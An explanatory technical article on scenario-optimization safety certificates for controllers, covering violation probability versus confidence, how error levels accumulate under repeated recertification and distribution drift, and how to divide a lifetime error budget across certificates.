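# Keeping a deployment-wide guarantee when safety certificates are recomputed many times

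## Certificates from samples and how their errors add up

Engineers who deploy a controller or a learned model usually want to know how often it will break its constraints, for example how often a robot will come too close to an obstacle or a power line will overload. They seldom know the probability distribution of the cases the system will meet, but they can use a sample of cases to compute a *certificate*. A certificate states that a given design's *violation probability*, the chance that a new case breaks the constraints under that design, is at most some limit ε. Because the sample is random, a certificate can be wrong, meaning that the true violation probability exceeds ε. The *certificate error level*, written β, is an upper bound on the probability that the sampling produces a wrong certificate, and 1 − β is the confidence.

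A certificate holds for the conditions that produced its sample. When conditions change, the operators have to recertify, which means computing a new certificate for the system in service, whether or not its design changes. Each recertification adds another chance of error. For example, a controller with 10 tuned parameters might stay in service for 120 months. Its operators tolerate a violation probability of up to 10%, but they issue certificates at ε = 5% to leave room for change. They expect the distribution of cases to move by at most 0.01 a month in total variation distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are. They set a *lifetime error budget* of 1%, the maximum allowed probability that at least one certificate issued during the ten years is wrong.

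Suppose they recertify every month at 99% confidence. Each certificate meets the 1% error budget on its own, but the budget applies to all 120 together. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one certificate is wrong is about 70%. Understanding where that number comes from, and when it is too pessimistic, requires knowing what β measures and how a sample produces it.

### Scenario programs

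Ideally, a design for uncertain conditions would meet its constraints in every possible case. There are usually infinitely many cases, and the resulting optimisation problem is often intractable. A *scenario program* instead finds the best design that meets the constraints in N sampled cases, which ordinary solvers can do.

In *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009) designed a compensator to suppress noise in a system whose parameters are known only roughly. They drew 5,206 versions of the system at random and chose the two gains that minimized the largest output variance among those versions, which was 1.16. By the theory, with probability at least 1 − 10⁻¹⁰, the variance exceeds 1.16 in at most 1% of all versions, including those not sampled.

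A problem with one decision variable shows how such a claim is possible. Suppose a designer chooses the smallest capacity that covers N sampled loads, which is the largest load in the sample. If the distribution of loads is continuous, this capacity falls short in more than a share ε of future cases only if all N sampled loads missed the top ε of the distribution, which happens with probability (1 − ε)^N. With 90 loads and ε = 5%, this probability is just under 1%.

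With d decision variables the same idea leads to the convex scenario theorem, which Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, proved in its sharp form. It rests on three assumptions:

- The N cases are independent draws from one distribution, the same distribution that produces future cases.
- The problem is convex. For every case, any design on the straight line between two acceptable designs is also acceptable.
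- Every sampled program is feasible, with some room inside its feasible region, and has a unique solution. A tie-break rule can supply the uniqueness.

Nothing else about the distribution matters, and the engineer need not know it. Write V for the violation probability of the solution. Then

P(V > ε) ≤ Σ (i = 0 to d − 1) C(N, i) · ε^i · (1 − ε)^(N − i),

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of N. The right-hand side is a binomial tail: it equals the probability of fewer than d successes in N independent trials that each succeed with probability ε.

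The binomial tail comes from counting the cases that determine the solution. Campi and Garatti call a sampled constraint a *support constraint* if removing it changes the solution, and a convex program in d variables has at most d of them. In a problem that always has exactly d, which they call fully supported, d of the N cases determine the design, and the design also satisfies the remaining N − d. A design computed from d cases alone has a violation probability of at most α with probability α^d, whatever the distribution. If its violation probability is α, it satisfies all the other N − d cases with probability (1 − α)^(N − d). There are C(N, d) ways to choose the d support constraints. Multiplying C(N, d) by (1 − α)^(N − d) and integrating over α above ε, with α distributed according to α^d, gives the binomial tail exactly. For convex problems with fewer support constraints, the tail is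 still an upper bound.

In practice an engineer picks ε and β and looks for the smallest N that brings the tail down to β. For the controller, with d = 10, ε = 0.05 and β = 0.01, the answer is 371 cases. Campi, Garatti and Prandini also state a formula that needs no search,

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d),

which asks for 585 cases here. It is safe and rather generous. The dependence on β is logarithmic in either version: Campi and Garatti list 581 cases for the same d and ε at β = 10⁻⁵, so an error level a thousand times smaller costs 210 more cases than the original 371. "Confidence is cheap", as Garatti and Campi, in *On the consistency of the risk evaluation in the scenario approach*, put it.

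The formula assumes that the program always has a solution. Calafiore (2010) showed in *Random Convex Programs* that if some samples can leave the program with no solution, d + 1 must replace d, and that Campi and Garatti were wrong to say otherwise in an earlier remark. Calafiore's counterexample has a single variable x and two equally likely constraints, x ≥ 1 and −2 ≤ x ≤ −1. When two constraints are drawn, they contradict each other half the time, leaving no solution. Otherwise the same constraint is drawn twice, and the solution violates the other one, so V = 0.5. The probability of obtaining a solution with V > 0.4 is therefore 0.5, but the formula with d = 1 would cap it at 0.6² = 0.36. The figures here assume that the controller's program is always feasible. If it were not, the correction would raise N from 371 to 398.

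The theorem is still in regular use. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026), for example, sizes its sample with a closed-form bound of this kind. Theorists have also relaxed several of the theorem's technical conditions. *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties* (Carè, Campi and Garatti, 2026) certifies properties that were not used in the design, again without a separate test set, but still models the data as independent draws from one fixed distribution.

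### Two different probabilities

ε and β are easy to confuse because both are small probabilities. The limit ε applies to how often new cases will break the constraints under a given design, while the error level β concerns the sample from which that design was computed. Because the solution depends on the sampled cases, its violation probability V is random. Once the sample is drawn, V is fixed, but the engineer doesn't know its value.

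If a thousand teams each drew their own 371 cases and solved the same scenario program, on average at most ten would end up with a design that violates its constraints more than 5% of the time. The other 990 or so designs would meet that limit, but could still violate the constraints in up to one case in twenty. A team whose design exceeded the limit could not tell this from its own data. Campi and colleagues mention an extreme example of an unlucky sample, in which the same case is drawn N times.

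*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) also separates these two quantities, but uses a quite different method that tests a robot's safety margins while the robot runs. One parameter sets how much risk makes a margin inadequate, so lowering it makes the requirement on the robot stricter. A second parameter bounds the probability of ever certifying an inadequate margin, so lowering it increases the evidence needed before the robot may rely on a margin.

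A certificate can be wrong by only a small amount, since the definition counts a design with a true violation probability of 5.1% as a failure, just as it does one at 50%. The theorem holds for every ε, so it also applies at 10%, the operators' actual limit. The probability that the 371 cases produce a design above that limit is no more than about 1 in 86 million, by the binomial tail. If conditions stay the same, most of the 1% error probability therefore comes from designs that miss 5% by a modest amount. This is less reassuring as conditions change, because the gap between 5% and 10% must also absorb the effect of those changes.

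### Checking a fixed design on fresh cases

Sometimes the design already exists and the operators only want to know whether it is still good enough. They can then run it on n fresh cases that played no part in choosing it. If the true violation probability is above ε, the design gets through all n without a failure with probability less than (1 − ε)^n. So the operators may certify a design that passes every case, provided that

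(1 − ε)^n ≤ β.

At ε = 0.05 and β = 0.01 this takes 90 cases, about a quarter of the 371 that the scenario program needs. The scenario program needs more because it uses the same data to choose the 10 parameters and to certify them. If an engineer adjusts the controller after looking at the 90 cases, the smaller number no longer applies and the engineer must draw a new set.

A test that allows no failures often rejects good designs. A controller with a true violation probability of 2%, well inside the limit, passes all 90 cases only 16% of the time. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers a test that allows some failures, as long as the binomial probability of seeing that few or fewer, computed at the limit ε, is at most β. It also calculates how likely a sound system is to be certified. With ε = 0.10 and β = 0.05, a system with a true error rate of 0.05 needs 179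 cases to have an 80% chance of certification.

The forgiving test and the scenario theorem use the same binomial sum. A fixed design that fails 9 of 371 held-out cases therefore gets the same certificate as a 10-parameter scenario program whose solution satisfies all 371 of its samples. Each parameter after the first weakens the certificate as much as one tolerated failure does.

β limits how often a held-out test issues a wrong certificate, as a fraction of all tests, including those that end without a certificate. The share of issued certificates that are wrong can be much higher. Suppose every controller submitted for testing has a true violation probability of 6%. Fewer than 0.4% of them will pass all 90 cases, which is well within β, but every certificate issued will be wrong.

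*Certified Safety Curation* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning from recorded data, repeated its certification 2,000 times for each combination of task, random seed and sample size. Across all draws, the rate of false certificates stayed below the set level in every case, reaching at most 7.8%. But among the certificates issued, the share that were wrong ranged from 7% on one task to nearly 100% on tasks where fewer than one draw in twenty led to a certificate. Those few certificates came mostly from samples that looked better than the data they were drawn from. A confidence level of 99% therefore does not guarantee that 99 of every 100 certificates in an operator's files are right.

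### From one certificate to 120

Let the 120 monthly samples be independent of one another, and let each certificate be wrong with probability exactly 0.01. One certificate is right with probability 0.99, and all 120 are right with probability 0.99^120, which is about 0.30. Hence

P(at least one wrong) = 1 − 0.99^120 ≈ 0.70.

The lifetime budget was 0.01, so the deployment overshoots it seventyfold.

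*On Repetitive Scenario Design* likens each solution of a scenario program to the toss of a biased coin, which yields either a good design or a bad one. The engineer repeats the program until a design passes a test on fresh cases, and only that design goes into service. Repetition helps here because it makes an eventual success likely. A deployment with monthly certificates puts every design into service, so repetition also makes it likely that a bad one will eventually be used.

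Independence is a strong assumption. Two monthly samples may share cases, and one month's design may be the starting point for the next. The *union bound* does without it: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. To see why, add up the probabilities of the separate events. Every outcome in which some event happens enters the sum at least once, and an outcome in which several happen together enters several times, so the sum can only overstate the total. For K certificates at error level β this gives

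P(at least one wrong) ≤ Kβ.

How much the union bound overstates the chance of an error depends on how the errors overlap. At one extreme, the operators keep the same design and recompute its certificate every month from the same file of cases. They then have 120 copies of one certificate, which are all right or all wrong, so the chance of an error over the ten years is still 1%. The union bound gives 120%, which is 120 times too high.

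The opposite extreme is a set of errors that can never happen together. Suppose we draw one of a hundred numbered tickets at random, and the k-th certificate is wrong exactly when we draw ticket k. Each certificate then has a 1% chance of being wrong, no two can be wrong at once, and the chance that one of the first K is wrong is exactly K%. The union bound is exact here, so nobody can improve on it without knowing something about the dependence. This example works only up to K = 100. Beyond that, events with a probability of 1% each must overlap, and the union bound exceeds one, so it gives no information about the chance of an error.

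| Certificates issued at β = 1% | Errors always coincide | Errors independent | Union bound (exact up to 100 if errors never coincide) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 12 | 1% | 11.4% | 12% |
| 60 | 1% | 45.3% | 60% |
| 100 | 1% | 63.4% | 100% |
| 120 | 1% | 70.1% | 120% (no information) |

The independent figure and the union bound are nearly equal for a year's worth of certificates, and the difference is negligible when Kβ is small enough to meet a 1% budget. So the operators lose little by using the union bound, which holds under any dependence. The bound fails at 120% because β = 0.01 is too large for this deployment. The operators can fix this by keeping the sum of the error levels within 1%, for instance with a spending schedule, a rule fixed in advance that gives each certificate a share of the 1%.

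The 70% figure is also calculated as if each certificate were wrong with the full probability β. That is correct for fully supported problems, but many real problems have fewer support constraints. Campi and Garatti (2016), in *Wait-and-judge scenario optimization*, fitted the smallest sphere around 1,000 random points in 100 dimensions, a problem with 101 variables. Only 28 of the points were support constraints. At β = 10⁻⁶, the theorem limits the share of new points that fall outside the sphere to 15.17%, and the true share was 3.67%. Some of that gap is expected at so small a β, but much of it arose because the problem had far fewer support constraints than variables. A deployment that solves such problems would produce wrong certificates less often than the table suggests. Operators who don't know whether their problem has this property have to plan with β.

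### Why the certificates have to be recomputed

If conditions never changed, the operators could certify the controller once at β = 0.01 and stay within the budget for all ten years. But the theorem and the held-out test both require future cases to come from the same distribution as the sample, and a system in service may itself change that distribution. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) describes this problem in power grids, where a screening method uses a quickly computed score to decide which possible equipment failures need no full check. The score's threshold is certified on historical data. When a learned controller pushes the grid into a more stressed regime, the same score corresponds to a higher chance of overload, and the risk from the skipped failures exceeds the certified level.

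Priye and colleagues measured a similar loss in software that routes users' requests and should act only on those within its scope. The default precision target was 90%. When they raised the share of out-of-scope requests to 30%, the precision of a policy calibrated on the old mixture fell to 75.3%. Such a certificate may have been correct when it was issued, but its β covers only the chance of an unlucky sample, not later changes in the distribution.

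The size of such a change can be measured by the *total variation distance*, which is the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event under two distributions. Suppose a controller meets calm weather in 70% of cases, gusts in 20% and storms in 10%, and some months later the shares are 65%, 22% and 13%. The largest change is in the probability of "gusts or storms", which rose from 30% to 35%, so the distance is 0.05. With a finite list of outcomes, the distance is also half the sum of the absolute changes (here 5, 2 and 3 points). In the routing data, out-of-scope requests made up 6.25% of the evaluation pool and 18.18% of the official test set, so the two distributions are at least 0.119 apart.

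The distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcomes in common. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey of optimisation under uncertain distributions, relates it to contaminated data. If a fraction r of the cases comes from an arbitrary other source, the mixture is at most r from the original. The distribution would therefore drift by 0.01 a month if cases of an entirely new kind replaced 1% of the cases each month. The distance also obeys the triangle inequality, so the total change is at most the sum of the monthly changes, which is 0.05 after five months of this drift.

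Total variation distance limits how much the probability of any event can change, including the event that a case breaks a design's constraints. If the distribution moves by some total variation distance, the violation probability of an unchanged design can therefore rise by at most that distance. It can rise by the full amount, because the new cases may be the ones the design cannot handle. The controller's operators certify a violation probability of 5% and tolerate 10%, which leaves 5 percentage points for drift before a certificate expires. Trakas and colleagues include a similar buffer because their certificates show only that the risk was low enough at some time in the past.

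Repeated redesign can keep up with a moving distribution. In a simulated path-planning problem whose obstacle swung back and forth, *Online Complexity Estimation for Repetitive Scenario Design* (2025) gave recent data more weight, and the violation probability stayed within its limit as often as intended. This result comes from one simulation and is not proven for drifting distributions in general. An operator who wants a guarantee has to sample new cases and compute a new certificate before the allowance runs out, and each new certificate uses part of the same 1%.

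## Choosing what to guarantee for the whole deployment

The 1% budget limits the chance that any certificate issued in ten years is wrong. But people who work near the controller will notice violations, and hundreds can occur even if every certificate is correct. The operators could instead limit the expected number of violations, or the chance that a violation ever happens. These targets need very different amounts of data, and meeting one does not imply meeting another. To compare them, suppose the controller handles 100 new cases a month, or 12,000 in ten years.

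### No wrong certificate

The operators meet this target if the error levels of all their certificates add up to at most 1%, as the union bound showed.

In return, all the certificates are correct simultaneously with probability 99%. An engineer can pick any month, even after looking at the results, and rely on the limit certified for it. This matters when ε is an input to another calculation, such as the safety analysis of a plant that contains the controller.

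The target limits violations only loosely. Even if every certificate is right and conditions do not change, the controller may break its constraints in 5% of cases, or 600 times in ten years.

### Few violations on average

A guarantee on the average violation probability needs no confidence level. Calafiore and Campi (2004), in *Uncertain convex programs*, proved that the solution of a convex scenario program with d variables and N cases has a mean violation probability of at most d/(N + 1). If N + 1 cases are drawn and the design is computed from the first N, the design can violate the last case only if that case is a support constraint of the program with all N + 1 cases, since otherwise removing it would leave the solution unchanged. At most d of the cases are support constraints, and each case is equally likely to be one, so the last case is one with probability at most d/(N + 1). A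 fully supported program always has exactly d support constraints, so its mean violation probability equals d/(N + 1).

Expected values add up even when the events are dependent, so over T uses

expected number of violations ≤ T · d/(N + 1).

With 371 cases per design, the controller's mean violation probability is 10/372, or 2.7%, and the operators should expect at most 323 violations in 12,000 cases. If they only wanted a mean of 5%, they would need just 199 cases per design.

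The bound has these conditions:

- The program is convex and has a unique solution for every sample.
- The sampled cases and each later case are independent draws from the same distribution. The later cases may depend on one another.
- If the distribution drifts after sampling, the drift adds to the mean. At 0.01 a month, with a new design every month, it adds at most one violation a month, or 120 in total.

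*The Scenario Approach for Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (Schildbach, Fagiano and colleagues, 2013) applies the same reasoning to a controller that solves a new scenario program at every time step. It is meant for systems such as building climate control, where a room may occasionally be too warm without much harm. In the paper's example, only two support constraints mattered for the next step, so 19 scenarios were enough for a 10% limit on violations (2/20). Over 10,000 simulated steps, the system violated its constraints 9.87% of the time. Earlier methods, which sought high confidence at every step, needed about 400 scenarios and produced violations about 0.05% of the time. This was much safer than the specification required, but it reduced the controller's performance.

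The bound can also be loose. In the sphere problem that Campi and Garatti used to illustrate their wait-and-judge method, it gives 101/1,001, or 10.1%, while the true figure was 3.67%. Garatti and Campi later proved that the number of support constraints actually found, divided by N, converges to the true violation probability as N grows. For the sphere, this estimate is 28/1,000, or 2.8%, which is closer than the bound but too low. The estimate can help with planning, but it can't replace a guarantee.

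Individual designs can also still be poor when the average is low. With 199 cases, a fully supported program produces a design above 5% about 46% of the time. How much this matters depends on how long each design stays in service. If the operators compute a new design from 371 fresh cases every month, good and bad designs largely cancel out, and the ten-year total has a standard deviation of about 20 around its mean of 323. If they keep the first design for all ten years, the mean is the same but the standard deviation is about 100.

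A robot experiment by Trakas and colleagues shows the same difference within single runs. They compared their certified controller with one that adjusts its safety margin to reach a target average, simulating 200 trips through a maze with each. At one setting the two had similar results, breaking the safety condition in 7.4% and 8.0% of steps and finishing in 51.3 and 51.2 seconds. The certified controller never used a margin whose estimated risk exceeded the 30% limit, while the averaging controller did so at least once in up to 65.5% of its trips. Either controller would suit operators who only pay for the total damage, but operators who must defend every moment of the operation need the certified one.

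### No violation at all

For some systems a single violation is a disaster, and the operators want to limit the chance that one ever occurs. Let β_total be the probability that any certificate used during T uses is wrong. Then

P(at least one violation in T uses) ≤ β_total + 1 − (1 − ε)^T.

The bound comes from dividing violations into those that happen under a wrong certificate and those that happen under a right one. The chance of any violation under a wrong certificate is at most β_total. If, at each use, a controller with a right certificate breaks its constraints with probability at most ε given everything that has happened so far, then each use multiplies the chance of having had no violation under a right certificate by at least 1 − ε. The chance of at least one such violation in T uses is therefore at most 1 − (1 − ε)^T, and adding this to β_total gives the bound. Trakas and colleagues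 prove a version for their robot, in which the first steps don't count because the robot begins with a margin already known to be safe.

The condition "given everything that has happened so far" is weaker than independence but still hard to satisfy. During a storm, the chance that the next case breaks the constraints may be far above the certified 5%, which is an average over all weather. Without the condition, the union bound still gives β_total + Tε if each case, taken by itself, follows the certified distribution. ε also has to include any drift since the sample was drawn.

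For the controller, one month is enough to make the bound useless. With ε = 5% and T = 100,

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%,

and adding the 1% for wrong certificates takes the total above 100%. This is only partly the fault of the bound. A fully supported design computed from 371 cases is usually better than 5%, but averaged over all such designs, the chance of at least one violation in 100 independent cases is still 91%. Correct certificates at this level therefore do very little to prevent a first failure. For the maze robot, with its 30% risk limit and a 20% allowance for wrong certificates, the bound reaches 100% five steps after the first certificate could be issued.

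Operators who want to avoid every violation have to limit ε as well as β. Suppose they accept a 5% chance of any violation in a month and reserve 1 percentage point for wrong certificates. They then need 1 − (1 − ε)^100 ≤ 4%, so ε can be at most 0.04%. A scenario program with 10 variables needs about 46,000 cases to certify this limit at β = 1%, compared with 371 before. Spreading the same 5% over all 12,000 cases would take more than five million cases per certificate. Even this many cases would not be enough for a drifting controller, because one month of drift can add a percentage point to the violation probability, about 25 times the 0.04% limit.

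Evidence from outside the sample can sometimes help. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes software whose assessors have good reason to believe that it contains few or no critical faults. With that prior confidence, n hours of testing without a failure can support the expectation of about 10n more failure-free hours. The controller's operators can't use this argument. The solution of a fully supported scenario program has some probability of violation by construction, so they have no grounds for believing that it is zero. If they can't accept any violation, they need a separate safeguard, such as a shutdown system, that works even when the controller fails.

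### How wrong a wrong certificate usually is

For fully supported programs, the violation probability follows a Beta distribution with parameters d and N − d + 1, and the binomial sum in the scenario theorem is its upper tail. *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (2025) notes that the theory bounds both this distribution and its mean, and that for fully supported programs both bounds are tight. The exact law therefore gives the severity of errors as well as their frequency. For the controller, with 371 cases:

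| True violation probability above | Chance for one new design | Share of wrong certificates |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 in 100 | all |
| 6% | 1 in 1,000 | 10% |
| 7% | 1 in 13,000 | 0.8% |
| 8% | 1 in 209,000 | 0.05% |
| 10% | 1 in 86 million | about 1 in 850,000 |

When a certificate is wrong, the true violation probability averages 5.4%. Over a month of 100 cases, that is, on average, less than half a violation above the most a correct certificate allows.

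The probabilities fall so fast because, with ten parameters, the violation probability stays fairly close to its mean. The mean is 2.7% and the standard deviation is 0.8 percentage points, so 10% is almost nine standard deviations above the mean. With a single parameter, the spread is wider relative to the mean, and the chance of exceeding 2ε is roughly β². That chance is about 1 in 13,000 in the earlier example of a capacity chosen to cover 90 sampled loads.

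Testing a fixed design on fresh cases also catches severe faults more reliably than mild ones. A design that fails in 10% of cases has the same 1 in 13,000 chance of passing all 90 tests. But a fixed design's failure probability does not follow a Beta distribution, so the share of severe errors depends on which designs people submit.

Under monthly recertification, the controller's 70% chance of a wrong certificate is the chance of exceeding the certified 5%, but the operators tolerate 10%. If they compute a new design every month, drift adds at most one percentage point before the next design replaces it, so only a design that starts above 9% can exceed the 10% limit. By the union bound, the chance that any of the 120 monthly designs starts above 9% is at most about 1 in 33,000. Operators who redesign monthly and care only about the 10% limit therefore hardly need a smaller β. A smaller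 β becomes necessary if they want to keep a design for up to five months, because drift can then add five percentage points, and a design that starts even slightly above 5% can exceed 10%.

### Sampling error and false assumptions

These guarantees assume that the sample represents future cases and that drift stays within its stated rate. The confidence level doesn't account for the chance that either assumption is wrong. Engineers may overlook this when they quote a confidence of 99.9999%, which is easy to reach because a smaller β requires few extra cases.

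*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes doubt due to limited evidence from doubt about assumptions. In its example, a system handles 4,602 test demands without failing. This supports a failure probability below 1 in 1,000 with 99% confidence, but only if the tests represent real use and the testers recognise every failure. Passing more tests would raise that confidence but would not make either assumption more credible.

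Suppose the controller's operators think there is a 2% chance that their sampling or drift assumptions are false. Together with the 1% budget, the chance of a wrong certificate is at most 3%. Cutting the budget to one in a billion lowers this bound to about 2%, and further cuts cannot take it below 2%. The 1% is a calculated frequency over repeated samples, while the 2% is a judgement, so adding them requires treating both as degrees of belief, as Bishop and colleagues do.

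They also work out what such doubt does to a single use. If someone believes with confidence 1 − x that the failure probability is at most y, and nothing else is known, the probability of failure on the next use could be as high as

x + y − xy.

This worst case assumes that the system will certainly fail if the belief is wrong. With y = 5%, the controller's figure is 7.9% at x = 3% and 6.9% at x = 2%, so eliminating sampling error lowers it by one percentage point. The worst case is far too pessimistic for sampling errors, because the Beta law puts the true failure rate at around 5.4%. No such law applies to false assumptions. If the sample contained no storms, a design might fail in every storm, and one mistake of this kind could invalidate all 120 certificates at once.

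Deployment can make the assumption false. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) studies decisions that change the distribution of the cases they are applied to. Its scenario guarantee applies to a new design under the distribution that the old design produced. Once the new design is in service, the distribution may change again, and no choice of β accounts for that.

Observing the system in service addresses this doubt better than choosing a smaller β. Bishop and colleagues consider an expert who is 99% confident that a system's failure probability is below 0.0005. Before any use, the worst-case probability of failure on the next demand is 0.0105. After 50 demands without a failure, it falls to 0.0006, because a system that always fails would already have failed. Those demands have to be typical of later use, so the check works best against faults that are already present and provides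 little evidence about future drift.

### What to write down first

A figure such as "1% over the lifetime" leaves several questions open, and the operators should settle them before issuing the first certificate.

The operators need to state the deployment's length in both certificates and uses. The budget for wrong certificates has to cover 120 certification attempts, while the expected number of violations depends on the 12,000 cases. Extending the service by two years adds 24 attempts, and the original 1% budget may already be used up. A deployment without an end date needs a different guarantee, such as a limit on the fraction of wrong certificates or on errors within a rolling window.

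The guarantee must also specify whether the error budget covers one system or a fleet. Suppose 50 controllers each have a 1% lifetime budget and use separate samples. If each uses its whole budget and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one controller receives a wrong certificate is about 39%. To keep the whole fleet within 1%, each controller can have a budget of only 0.02%. If all 50 share one design, one sample and the same operating conditions, a single 1% budget covers them, but an error then affects every controller. The expected number of affected controllers is at most 0.5 whether each has its own 1% budget or all share one. A company that can repair one controller at a time may prefer separate certificates, while a regulator who wants no errors anywhere may prefer a shared one.

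Operators also need a rule for refused certificates, which occur when a scenario program has no solution or a design fails its test. By the definition used here, a refusal is not an error, since nobody has issued a false statement. The scenario theorem is consistent with this definition. For programs that may have no solution, with Calafiore's correction from d to d + 1, it bounds the probability that a run yields a design that exceeds ε. But each attempt uses its share of the budget even if it ends in a refusal, because it could have produced a wrong certificate, so an engineer who draws a new sample and tries again needs another share. The operators must also decide what runs in the meantime. The robot of Trakas and colleagues falls back on its large safe margin, with which it takes 54.4 seconds to get through the maze instead of 51.3. A system without such a fallback may have to stop,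 and its operators should then count refusals as a separate kind of failure.

Finally, someone must have the authority to set the budget. Bishop and colleagues describe the licensing of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain in the early 1990s. The software of its main protection system was supposed to fail on at most 1 in 10,000 demands, but the experts could not agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant found that 1 in 1,000 was enough, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a backup, and the regulators accepted that figure. Nobody had stated the confidence required in either number. For the controller, the people accountable for the consequences should set both the 10% limit and the 1% budget before the engineers know how many samples each choice will require.

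## Dividing the error budget and paying for it in samples

By the union bound, the operators may divide their 1% lifetime error budget among the 120 certificates in any way they like. A certificate with a smaller share needs a larger sample, so the division determines how many samples the guarantee requires. Sample sizes grow only with the logarithm of 1/β, so the increase is usually modest, but a badly chosen division can still make late certificates require several times as many samples as necessary.

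### An equal split

If the operators know they will make at most K attempts, they can give each attempt an equal share of the lifetime budget B, so each certificate gets the error level β = B/K. Statisticians call this the Bonferroni correction. For the controller, β is 0.01/120, or about 0.0083%.

This division wastes very little of the budget, even when the errors are independent. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (Dubey and Huo, 2026) considers a question-answering service that needs a new certificate after every upgrade. Splitting 5% among 100 independent certificates keeps the chance of any error at about 4.9%, compared with 99.4% if each certificate has the full 5%. For the controller, if the 120 possible errors are independent, the chance of at least one at the reduced level is 0.995%, just under the 1% allowed.

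At the reduced level, the scenario theorem asks for 521 cases per certificate, 40% more than the 371 that a single certificate at 1% needs. The simple formula for N shows where the increase comes from. With β = B/K it becomes

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/B) + ln K + d).

For the controller, ln(1/B) is 4.6, ln K is 4.8 and d is 10. A single certificate needs 40 × 14.6, or about 584 cases, and each of 120 certificates needs 40 × 19.4, or about 776. The formula overstates both numbers, but it shows that K enters only through ln K, which is added to d. The number of certificates therefore matters proportionally less when a design has more parameters.

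Alamo, Tempo and colleagues (2015) proved in *Randomized methods for design of uncertain systems* that the factor of 2 in the formula can be reduced to 1.59 and d can be replaced by d − 1. Their version gives 431 cases for one certificate and 582 for each of 120, much closer to the exact figures.

The sample size for a held-out test has no d term, so it grows in proportion to the logarithm and roughly doubles, from 90 to 184 fresh cases. The larger test is also harder to pass. A controller with a true violation probability of 2% passes the 90-case test 16% of the time but the 184-case test only 2.4% of the time. Operators who rely on held-out tests for a long deployment should therefore allow some failures. With 521 fresh cases they can allow nine failures, and the same controller then passes about 40% of the time.

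K has to count every statement that might be wrong, and a single certificate can contain several. *RubricWorld* (2026) describes a method for revising the scoring instructions of AI graders in which each round produces one bound on how much a revision corrects the grader and further bounds on how much it may worsen performance elsewhere. The simplest allocation divides the round's error probability equally among these bounds. The paper warns that the error budget for a joint claim about several rounds has to cover the statements in all of those rounds. If each monthly certificate for the controller made four statements, the operators would have to divide the 1% by 480, and each statement would need 560 cases.

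### Recertifying more often

Operators who worry about drift may want to recertify every week or every day. The following table shows the effect of splitting the 1% equally among the certificates computed over ten years of service, at ε = 5%.

| Schedule | Certificates | Error level of each | Cases per new design | Cases for all new designs | Cases per held-out test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 1 | 1% | 371 | 371 | 90 |
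| Monthly | 120 | 0.0083% | 521 | 62,520 | 184 |
| Weekly | 520 | 0.0019% | 562 | 292,240 | 212 |
| Daily | 3,650 | 0.00027% | 616 | 2,248,400 | 250 |

Going from monthly to daily certificates makes each sample only 18% larger, but the operators need 30 times as many samples, so the total number of cases rises by a factor of 36. Almost all of that increase comes from collecting new data more often, and most of it would remain even if the operators ignored the lifetime budget. Monthly certificates at 1% each would already require 44,520 cases, and keeping the lifetime guarantee adds 18,000.

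The total matters because the samples have to come from current conditions. The controller handles only 100 cases a month in service, so even monthly recertification requires the operators to collect most of their 521 cases separately. Daily recertification would require over 600 new cases every day. Making a single certificate's error level stricter adds few cases, but each recertification still needs a fresh sample.

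### When nobody knows how many certificates there will be

An equal split requires a limit on K. Without one, a constant error level eventually uses up any budget, however small the level is. The operators can instead use a spending schedule whose shares shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. Shares proportional to 1/k don't work, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. These four do, where the k-th certificate gets the stated fraction of the budget:

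- **Halving:** 1/2^k, so the shares are a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on.
- **Inverse squares:** 6/(π²k²). The factor is there because the sum of 1/k² is π²/6.
- **Telescoping:** 1/(k(k + 1)). Each share equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), so the first K shares add up to exactly 1 − 1/(K + 1).
- **Logarithmic:** 1/(2.11 (k + 1) ln²(k + 1)). This is the 1/(k ln²k) series, shifted by one place because ln 1 is zero and divided by its sum.

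With a 1% budget, the error levels are:

| Schedule | k = 1 | k = 12 | k = 120 | k = 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | 0.50% | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.5 × 10⁻³⁹ | 5.8 × 10⁻³⁶⁴ |
| Inverse squares | 0.61% | 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Telescoping | 0.50% | 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.9 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Logarithmic | 0.49% | 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.8 × 10⁻⁸ |

The next table gives the number of cases the controller needs at each of these levels, with the simple formula's larger figure in brackets.

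| Schedule | k = 1 | k = 12 | k = 120 | k = 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | 395 (612) | 619 (917) | 2,305 (3,912) | 17,252 (33,856) |
| Inverse squares | 388 (605) | 540 (803) | 665 (988) | 783 (1,172) |
| Telescoping | 395 (612) | 528 (787) | 653 (968) | 771 (1,152) |
| Logarithmic | 395 (613) | 533 (793) | 629 (932) | 709 (1,055) |

Halving is a poor choice for a long deployment. The logarithm of 2^k is proportional to k, so each certificate needs a fixed number of cases more than the one before. Under the other schedules, the sample size grows with the logarithm of k, and the 1,200th certificate needs between 80 and 118 more cases than the 120th. Not knowing K therefore leads to a fairly small increase in sample size. At the 120th certificate, the telescoping schedule requires 653 cases, compared with 521 under an equal split.

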